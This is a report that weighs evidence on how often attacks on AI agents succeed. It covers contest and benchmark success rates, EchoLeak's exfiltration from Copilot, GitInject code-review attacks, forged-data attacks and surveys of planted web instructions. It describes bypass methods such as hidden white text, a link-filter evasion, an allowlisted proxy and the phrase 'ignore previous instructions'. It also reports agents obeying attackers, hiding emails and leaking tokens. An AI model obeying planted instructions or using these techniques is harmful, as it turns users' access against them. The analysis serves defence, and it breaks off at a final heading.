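# Attacks on AI agents: the gap between demonstration and mass exploitation, and how defenders can use it

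## What is an attack on an AI agent, and when is it exploited at scale?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads content and takes actions through tools such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service. Someone who misleads a chatbot that only answers questions usually gets no more than a bad answer. An agent with access to an inbox can send mail, and an attacker who influences the agent gains some of that access. Researchers have studied the problem heavily, but attacks in real use are scarcer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) identifies 37 papers describing prompt injection, the best-known type of attack, by October 2025. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the email-security company Proofpoint on what criminals advertise on closed forums, attributes the vast majority of reporting on attacks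 to research and speculation rather than observed exploitation.

### Why agents are exposed

An agent works in a loop, which Wang and colleagues divide into six steps. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch reference material from a database, and may reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, naming a tool and its parameters. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's working memory (its "context"), where it affects the next round.

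The model receives everything in that context as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened. Developers mark the parts with labels and separators, but these are also text, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the words after one label as commands and the words after another as information. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes this as the lack of a hard isolation boundary. Developers train models to put the user's instructions first, which makes this behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

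Older technologies had the same weakness. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Engineers ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. The remedy was the parameterised query, which fixes in advance what counts as data.

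Language models have no equivalent remedy so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there may never be one, because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. He says developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage, but should plan for some to work.

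An agent can't simply ignore every instruction that comes from outside, because it often needs to take direction from what it finds. A coding agent has to follow a project's configuration files, and a user may ask an agent to choose between two actions depending on what a document says. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing tests partly because the test tasks never require the agent to take direction from outside content.

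An attack through outside content is usually called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, to make it act for the attacker rather than its user. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the malicious text. An indirect attacker needs no access to the user's conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker only has to get the text into a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will consult. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that a user can set off the attack with an innocent request, and that an attacker can put the same text on many pages and reach many agents without contacting any of them.

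### One email, from delivery to action

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) works through an example of an attack on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. A language model that OpenAI had trained to find such attacks discovered this one in testing, so it harmed no one.

The attacker starts by sending the user an email, which needs no attachment or link. The instruction inside may be invisible to a person. Proofpoint found a tool for sale that writes such instructions in white text on a white background, which a program processing the message can still read. The email has no effect unless an agent opens it.

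Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While looking through the inbox for this task, the agent reads the attacker's message. The model's context now contains two competing instructions, the user's request and the attacker's instruction to send a resignation letter to the chief executive, and the model has to write its next tool call from both. In OpenAI's test, the model treated the attacker's instruction as authoritative, so the agent resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

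The agent used its permissions to read and send mail, and no software malfunctioned. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the two parts of such an attack with terms from software security: a "source", through which the attacker influences the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the inbox was the source and the ability to send mail was the sink.

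The attack can also fail at several points. The model may ignore the planted text, or the program may ask the user to confirm before sending anything. An agent that could read mail but not send it could at most have written a draft. So an investigator who finds the email in an inbox knows that someone tried the attack, but knows very little about what happened next.

### Three routes to the same permissions

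Hidden instructions are the attack route specific to language models. The attacker controls only some of the data that the agent's tools retrieve, so the attack's success depends on how the model interprets that data. The planted data does not have to be a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats instructions as the most representative case of a wider problem, in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for some other part of its context.

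Malicious packages and extensions work differently. Users give agents new abilities by installing add-ons, and an attacker can publish an add-on that does harm once it is in place. Its code then runs with whatever access the user or the agent has granted, and nobody needs to persuade the model of anything. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack: it reaches its victims through software that they install and trust. The method long predates agents. Condon, Fewer and Beek (2024), in *2024 Attack Intelligence Report*, written for the security company Rapid7, include a 2023 campaign in which attackers put a backdoor into the desktop application of 3CX, a telecommunications company. For agents, an unofficial summary of a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *MITRE ATLAS*, already lists the publication of poisoned tools through marketplaces as a technique. (Wang and colleagues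 use "supply chain" more narrowly, for malicious text in training data or in an agent's reference database.)

An attacker can also exploit ordinary software flaws in the program around the model. That program stores passwords, runs commands and often listens on a network, and it can have bugs such as a missing login check or an input field whose contents it executes. An attacker who finds one may take over the agent without sending the model any input. Condon and colleagues found that most of the widely exploited flaws of recent years had simple causes like these.

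Attackers can combine these routes, for instance by using a web page to instruct an agent to install a malicious package. The distinction is still useful because the routes need largely different remedies. A patch fixes a software flaw, and a marketplace can remove a malicious extension, but neither protects an agent from malicious instructions in an email.

An attack on an AI agent targets the agent and, through it, the person or organisation using it. This differs from an attack by an agent, which usually happens because a criminal has directed the agent at some other target. For example, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, which is evidence of what attackers do with AI, not of how often they hijack other people's agents.

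### Five stages of evidence

A report of an "attack" on an agent may describe a laboratory exercise or a theft. The table sorts such reports by what their evidence shows.

| Stage | Evidence it requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | A test in which the attack works on a named system, under stated conditions (a proof of concept) | An argument that the attack ought to work |
| Planted | Attack text, or a malicious package, in a place where a real agent could read or install it | An attack tool on sale; a tutorial that quotes attack text |
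| Obeyed | Records showing that an agent in ordinary use carried out the attacker's instruction | A model that complies in a researcher's test |
| Harmful to a confirmed victim | A known person or organisation that suffered an effect, such as lost data, lost money or a compromised machine | An agent that obeyed without consequence |
| Routine | Repeated success against many unrelated victims, usually for gain | A large number of attempts; one very large victim |

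Establishing that someone has planted an attack takes more than a search for known attack phrases. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for such phrases and then had to weed out tutorials, source-code examples and news articles about prompt injection. They could confirm only about half of their matches. Even a genuine instruction to a machine may not be hostile, since some site owners write them to keep AI systems away from their content. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an indirect prompt injection attack requires an instruction in outside data, but such an instruction is not always an attack.

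The hardest step to document is an agent obeying an injection that an attacker has planted. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and notes that a detector may react to attack wording without showing whether the attack controls the model's response. To show that control, an investigator needs the agent's own records. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Operators who do this can trace an action back to the text that caused it, while outsiders who scan the web can count only the injections that attackers have planted.

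A large number of attempts is poor evidence of exploitation at scale, because most or all of them may fail. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a public contest in which people tried to extract secrets by email from a test assistant running on the agent software OpenClaw. They made about 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. This was one contest on one configuration, so it is weak evidence of how well agents in general resist attacks.

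For packages and software flaws, "obeyed" means there is proof that the attacker's code ran on a real user's system, since the model may play no part. The stages describe what people know and need not follow the order of events. Of the widely exploited software flaws that Condon and colleagues tracked through the start of 2024, attackers had used 53% before the software's producer could issue a fix. So defenders may hear of victims before they see any demonstration. Attacks on agents could come to light the same way, and some victims may never learn that a planted instruction was the cause.

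Existing scales separate demonstrated attacks from real ones, but they don't measure how widely an attack is used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of maturity for the techniques in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these levels. The fourth version of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, has a similar scale that runs from unreported through proof of concept to attacked, as Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* explains. Both scales stop at the first real attack, so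 a technique with one victim gets the same grade as one with ten thousand.

### How many victims make it mass exploitation?

Mass exploitation is the routine use of an attack against many unrelated victims, usually for gain. There is no agreed minimum number of victims. Condon and colleagues call a flaw a "widespread threat" when attackers use it to compromise many organisations across many industries and regions, without saying how many. Mass exploitation doesn't require many attackers, since in nearly a quarter of the widespread threats they identified, a single adversary compromised dozens or hundreds of organisations in one planned operation.

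The Rapid7 team also complains that people use the term too freely. In some cases, supposed mass exploitation turned out to be a public proof of concept "lazily thrown at the internet" that could not work on the systems it hit. Honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers, make this worse because their data often doesn't distinguish a clumsy attempt from a real compromise. Since 2023, the team has therefore counted a flaw as exploited only after confirming that attackers succeeded against production systems.

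The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts attempted exploitation, including an attack that succeeds only against a honeypot, but excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept. To be listed, a flaw must also have a public identification number and a clear remedy. These requirements suit bugs in the programs that run agents, but a hidden instruction in an email may have neither a number nor a remedy.

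In *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts*, Jericho (2024) objects that CISA's demand for rigorous proof makes its catalogue lag behind the mass exploitation of some flaws, which puts organisations that rely on it at a disadvantage. His objection is reasonable when defenders are deciding whether to patch this week, because attempted attacks are a useful early warning, but they are much weaker evidence that criminals are succeeding at scale.

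For agents, the two measures could differ in either direction. Copying an instruction onto thousands of pages takes almost no effort and may affect nobody, while a single instruction planted on a page that many agents read could produce many victims. Anyone claiming mass exploitation should therefore report the number of confirmed, unrelated victims, the period of the attacks, and the evidence that the agents followed the instructions.

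## What have researchers shown that attackers could do?

In tests, agents built on models from nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have all carried out attackers' instructions. Much of the best evidence comes from a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time.

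The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools such as email, worked on code, or operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each began partway through a conversation, just before the agent read outside content that the participant had partly written. To succeed, the participant's text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of this out of its final reply. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing message had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

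Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

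These rates count only concealed attacks, so they understate how often some real attackers would succeed. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, and a thief who needs a password once may not care whether the user finds out.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. So an attacker who can break the most resistant model may not need to know which model a victim uses. However, many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

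### Newer models and persistent attackers

All the contest models date from 2025, and developers have since reported large improvements in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark for one attempt and for 15. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. The 96.23% figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

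| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, published by Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | same | 15 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | same | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with GPT-Red | average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, with GPT-Red | average per query | 0.21% |

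The two tests use different attacks and count success differently, so their results can't rank Astra against Opus 5. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with that attacker. Anthropic benefits from a comparison that its own model wins, although an outside company built the benchmark.

Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

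Even a low rate per attempt can grow quickly when the attacker keeps trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a chance of about 63% of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts usually aren't independent. According to Gray Swan's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would imply about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half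 of all targets and no chance against the other half, the average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against only about 43% of targets.

Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect. In the contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes rose faster for a while, possibly because participants had found an effective template and were reusing it.

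If an attacker sends one text to 100 people who use the same agent, their agents are likely to respond alike, so the attack may fail against all of them or succeed against many at once. An average success rate can't show which will happen, and the difference matters a great deal for mass exploitation.

### False facts instead of orders

The tests above mostly measure how well agents resist planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes an attack that leaves the user's task intact but falsifies the information the agent acts on.

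Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a discussion on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent's tool returns each comment with its author's name and role. An attacker posts a comment that imitates the format of these records, so that it seems to contain a second comment in which the maintainer recommends a command. An ordinary program would parse this as one comment with odd punctuation, but the model often interprets it as two, and the agent runs the attacker's command, treating it as the fix the user requested.

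The researchers made this work against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They also forged the record of a code review, which led the same three agents to merge malicious code they had never inspected. On shopping pages, they put a fake "Read More" button in a product review and gave it the reference number of the real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser all clicked "Buy Now" as a result. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which labels page elements with random strings that an attacker can't guess.

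Several of these attacks still needed a person's approval. By default, all three coding agents require approval before running a command, including the merge. Claude in Chrome also required approval before clicking, but its message didn't show which element it would click or why. The coding agents showed their reasoning, which repeated the false claim that the maintainer had suggested the fix or that the code was safe. The researchers tested the forgery directly, but their conclusion that users would probably approve is a judgment, though a plausible one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared.

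In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, 0.2% of 935 ordinary planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that used forged data. A filter for catching injected instructions detected none of the 108. A strict system that tracks where data came from stopped them all, but it also cut the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. Still, a model's resistance to planted instructions is weak evidence that it will also reject forged data.

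### EchoLeak: data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot

An agent can leak data even when it has no permission to send anything. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed this with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's work email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how the attack worked in *EchoLeak*.

The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a normal business request but contains a hidden instruction for Copilot. Microsoft's classifier for catching prompt injection missed this wording. Later the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instruction and puts sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The application automatically tries to load the image, and that request carries the data out. The employee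 clicks nothing and sees at most what looks like a broken image.

The researchers had to get past two further safeguards. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but its filter didn't catch links written in a less common format. The application also loaded images only from approved addresses, so the researchers used a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch content from other addresses on request.

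Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the evidence is of a demonstration. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. It had the best view of its own systems, but also an interest in saying that no customers were harmed. Reddy and Gujral also found no report of criminal use. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of data-theft attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

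### Agents that review code

Software projects increasingly use agents to review proposed changes, known as pull requests. A stranger can submit one, and the agent reviews it while holding credentials for the project. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the coding-tool maker Cline. They ran each attack five times, using real review workflows in temporary GitHub projects. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

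The placement of the malicious text mattered more than its wording. Coding agents look for a configuration file containing standing instructions from the project's owner. In the tested setups, an attacker could include such a file in the pull request, and the agent loaded it as if it came from the owner before starting the review. Both attacks of this kind succeeded against seven of the nine models the team compared. When the team put malicious text in the pull request's description instead, six of the nine resisted every attempt. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in this comparison.

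In one attack, the reviewing agent, Claude, read in the file that another team handled comparisons in security code. It then did not flag a deliberately weak password-style check, which it had flagged when the file was absent. Other attacks made the agent post the project's access token in a public comment.

These results apply only to projects that let strangers trigger the agent without a maintainer's approval. The team also changed one setting in Google's workflow so that outside contributions could reach stored secrets, a choice some real projects would not make. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate as high as 43%.

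Running the real workflows revealed successful attacks that simulators missed. The team compared its live results with the predictions of three widely used simulators on 69 attack paths, 14 of which worked. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight paths that GitHub's own restrictions blocked. The other two missed all 14. These simulators weren't designed for software pipelines, but their errors are a reason for caution about treating any simulated success rate as a forecast. The 49.1% figure for forged data comes from a version of AgentDojo, so the successful attacks on shipping products are important support for it.

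### From a working attack to a profitable one

In most demonstrations, the attacker doesn't have to find a victim. Contest participants knew that an agent would read their text next. An attacker using EchoLeak would have needed a Copilot user's email address, and that user would then have had to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the attacker's email. Code-reviewing agents are easier to find because many projects publish their workflow files. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 such files on GitHub that mentioned Anthropic's review tool. The count doesn't measure how many of those projects let strangers start the agent.

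Participants in the contest could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Replays of attacks found in the wild avoid this problem, since their writers had no such help. Forging data takes similar knowledge, because the attacker has to imitate the agent's internal format. An attacker can often learn the format by running a copy if anyone can install the product, but learning the format of a company's private agent would usually take more work.

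An attack may also stop working before attackers recoup what they spent on it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it, without customers having to do anything. Anyone relying on the same chain of flaws would have lost every target at once. Flaws in how projects configure their agents can last longer, since each project may have to change its own settings. Isbarov and colleagues recommend a one-line change that blocks one kind of token theft, but every affected project has to make it.

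Finally, an attacker who controls an agent still has to turn that control into money. An agent tricked into pressing "Buy Now" costs its user money, but the attacker gains only if they are selling the product or can intercept the delivery. Someone who steals documents has to find a buyer or a victim who will pay to keep them private. A stolen project token is useful to a thief who can exploit it further, such as by publishing a tampered release that reaches the project's users. The researchers had no reason to take these last steps, so their success rates are a poor guide to what an attack would earn.

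## How many attacks are planted on web pages, and do they work?

In the most detailed public count so far, researchers found instructions aimed at AI systems on about eight in every million web pages. Website owners wrote most of them, often to annoy or repel the programs that copy their pages, and very few were meant to steal anything. When the researchers showed a sample of these pages to language models, the models rarely followed the instructions. Security companies have also found a few pages designed to make agents spend money, but they haven't identified anyone who lost money this way.

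### Ten instructions per million addresses

The count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched it for 3,963 phrases instead. They built the list by collecting wording such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and published attacks, then swapping in synonyms.

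The search found 27,860 matches in the archive, and the team confirmed 12,075 of them. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and surroundings, then judged whether each text worked as an instruction to a machine or only quoted one. However, the team accepted every match in an HTTP header, the information a server sends before a page, as genuine because it saw no ordinary reason for such a phrase to be there.

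To collect more examples, the team also searched Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet. This added 3,312 instances and brought the total to 15,387. The extra finds are useful for studying what people write, but they don't belong in an estimate of how common the practice is. For that, only the archive will do:

12,075 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 10 per million addresses

It is a mistake to quote a rate of 13 per million, which comes from dividing all 15,387 instances by the same 1.2 billion. Those instances include results from Censys and Shodan searches, which returned only pages that already matched a phrase, so nobody knows how many other pages belong in the denominator.

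Some pages contain several instructions, so the 12,075 instances appear on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Those pages belong to only 285 hosts, about one host in 87,000. The host count is often more informative, since an operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages by changing one setting.

These rates don't measure how likely an agent is to encounter an instruction while it works. Agents don't visit pages at random, and the team found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. An agent that stays on well-known sites would probably encounter fewer instructions than the average suggests. But one malicious page near the top of the search results could reach many agents while adding almost nothing to the count.

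### Who wrote them, and what they wanted

Site operators wrote 81% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people posting their own material on someone else's platform, such as a job advertisement or a marketplace listing. Only 220 instances, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user contributions. An attacker who wants to use a popular site without controlling it has to use one of these last two methods. An attacker can also set up a website, but then has to get agents to visit it.

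The team labeled all 15,387 instances by purpose and gave some more than one label, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat one word endlessly |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse it |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in the reply |
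| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend a product, or cite this page as the authority |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal passwords or the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, which makes the web look more hostile than it probably is. The most common text in the collection, with 3,504 instances on 373 hosts, asks for random numbers. In one example, the site's owner follows this request with a declaration about companies that train AI on the site's content. The host counts suggest that this combination is common. Of the 2,042 hosts in the collection, 1,864 have disruptive text, and at least 1,617 of those must also have text meant to protect content. Most of these owners seem to be fighting programs that copy their pages, with no evident interest in harming people who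 use agents.

Instructions written for gain are a small minority. Promotion accounts for about 10% of the instances and attempted data theft for less than 0.1%. Another 1% (157 instances) contain destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables. The study has no category for fraudulent payments. Of the promotional instances, 542 are demands that an AI system cite the page as a source, and all of these come from two hosts.

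The texts are also repetitive. The team sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of all instances. The team sees this as a sign that the practice is becoming routine, but notes that the data doesn't show coordination. Four of the ten most common templates each come from a single host, so some of the repetition comes from individual owners using the same line on every page.

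Many of the instructions are old. The team looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and about 66% of the copies from a year before already contained an instruction. The sample included only pages that still had instructions in October 2025, not pages whose owners had removed them by then, so the 66% figure doesn't show that the number of pages with instructions grew by about half in a year.

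### What models did with the instructions

To find out whether the instructions work, the team chose 100 different texts at random and one page containing each. It gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers then checked by hand whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page. Unlike the participants in the Gray Swan contest, the writers of these texts couldn't see the model or its task, so the test is closer to what a careless attacker would achieve.

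The models complied in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The format greatly affected how often they complied. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| What the model received | Complied | Run failed | Complied, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
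| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The likely explanation is that most planted text is hidden from human visitors, for example in a source code comment or by shrinking it to nothing. A model that receives the source code can see that the text was hidden, which is a sign that something is odd. Once a program has reduced the page to plain text, the instruction looks like any other sentence. The longer formats also caused some models to produce no usable answer, but this accounts for little of the difference.

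The three smallest models complied most often, in 8% of their plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Across all formats, the two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, complied in five of 800 runs and pointed out the planted instruction in about a quarter of their runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the instruction and still obeyed it, for example by warning about the text and then switching to German as instructed.

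The 1.6% average gives every text equal weight, so a template with thousands of copies counts no more than a text that appeared once. About half of the instances in the collection are in HTTP headers, which only the raw response format includes. If the sample contained such texts, some of the runs in the other three formats couldn't have tested them. Agents that never read headers can't obey instructions in them either, which limits the danger of about half the collection.

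Suppose an agent reads random pages from the archive as plain text and obeys 3.9% of the planted instructions it encounters. With eight affected pages per million, a very rough estimate is that it would obey one about once in every three million pages. Usually the result would be a spoiled summary. The models in this test had no tools, so the study can't show how often an agent that obeys in its summary would also send an email or make a payment. Longer tasks could make agents more or less vulnerable.

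### A 32% rise from an unknown number

Google searched the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the intent behind each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, such as a request that AI assistants change their tone, and guidance from authors who wanted extra context in summaries of their pages. Other sites promoted a business or tried to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI systems to a page that streams text endlessly.

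The researchers labelled text malicious if it attempted to steal or destroy data. They found few attempts at theft, and the example they gave was a website author's experiment. The destructive texts were instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, but were so simple that Google considers them unlikely to succeed. The researchers saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though other researchers had published working theft techniques in 2025. Attackers could have copied those techniques with little effort, so the lack of advanced attacks is fair evidence that few people were seriously trying to steal data through ordinary web pages.

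However, Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the cases were independent, chance could easily explain the smaller rise but couldn't plausibly explain the larger one.

Even large numbers would be hard to interpret, because Google doesn't say whether it counted pages or websites, and one owner can add hundreds of pages at once. Common Crawl's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, so a larger edition would contain more malicious pages even if they had become no more common. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

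If cases kept growing at this pace, they would triple in a year, but a comparison of two months is a weak basis for that forecast. The figure suggests that interest is growing, but it can't show how common malicious pages are. It also can't show whether attacks have become more successful, because Google counted planted text rather than its effects. Google expects the number and quality of attacks to increase because agents are becoming more capable and attackers are automating their work. It bases this prediction mostly on incentives and uses the 32% increase as supporting evidence.

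### Cases from security companies

Three security companies have published collections of web pages with planted attacks. These collections can't be used to measure how common attacks are, but they are the best place to look for attacks meant to make money.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes the clearest example. A page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments, also contained 24 attempts to persuade an automated advertising reviewer to approve it. The scammers put considerable work into deceiving the AI system. They made some of the text too small to see, repeated it in several languages, and encoded other parts so that the visitor's browser would decode them after a delay. They also labelled the layers in the code. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded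 against an advertising checker in use.

The report's 12 other cases vary widely. One is a page that imitates a betting site and includes text for AI systems describing it as the only trusted source. Others are attempts to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money, take out a subscription or send $5,000 through PayPal. One harmless case is a blog post about accessibility that includes a request for the word "cabbage" five million times.

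Unit 42 grades each case by what its author wants, because defenders rarely see which attacks succeed. It therefore gives its highest grade, "critical", to a comment that tells AI systems to delete their database. Google found similar commands and considered most of them experiments or pranks. Google's reading seems more likely, since a stranger gains nothing by wiping someone's files. But an agent with the necessary access would destroy the files if it obeyed, even if the author was joking.

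The company also reports that 28.6% of its detections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. It doesn't publish the total number of detections, so 14.2% could mean a few pages or thousands.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. Forcepoint published the post in the same week of April as Google's. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both posts and said the web is "slowly but surely" filling up with traps for agents. Sewani attributes all ten pages to attackers, but several look more like jokes or self-promotion. One hidden notice forbids AI systems to discuss the page and suggests a poem about corn instead. Another asks them to credit the site's author and to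 keep mentioning cows. A third is in a section of code labelled "AI funnies".

Even the page containing a request for a secret API key, a password that programs use, may be innocent. It may well be part of a hacking exercise, because it also contains an instruction to AI systems not to give away "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in such exercises.

Sewani concludes that organised groups are sharing tools, because the same wording appears on different sites. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but no evidence of coordination. A simpler explanation is that website owners copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other, though a few could still be sharing attack tools.

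The collections also overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the problem. The PayPal page is on both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's. A Forcepoint case that sends users to a gaming site closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on a single host. Zscaler, a third security company, traces the running-shoe site on Unit 42's list to the same GitHub account as nine other sites.

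### Did any agent pay?

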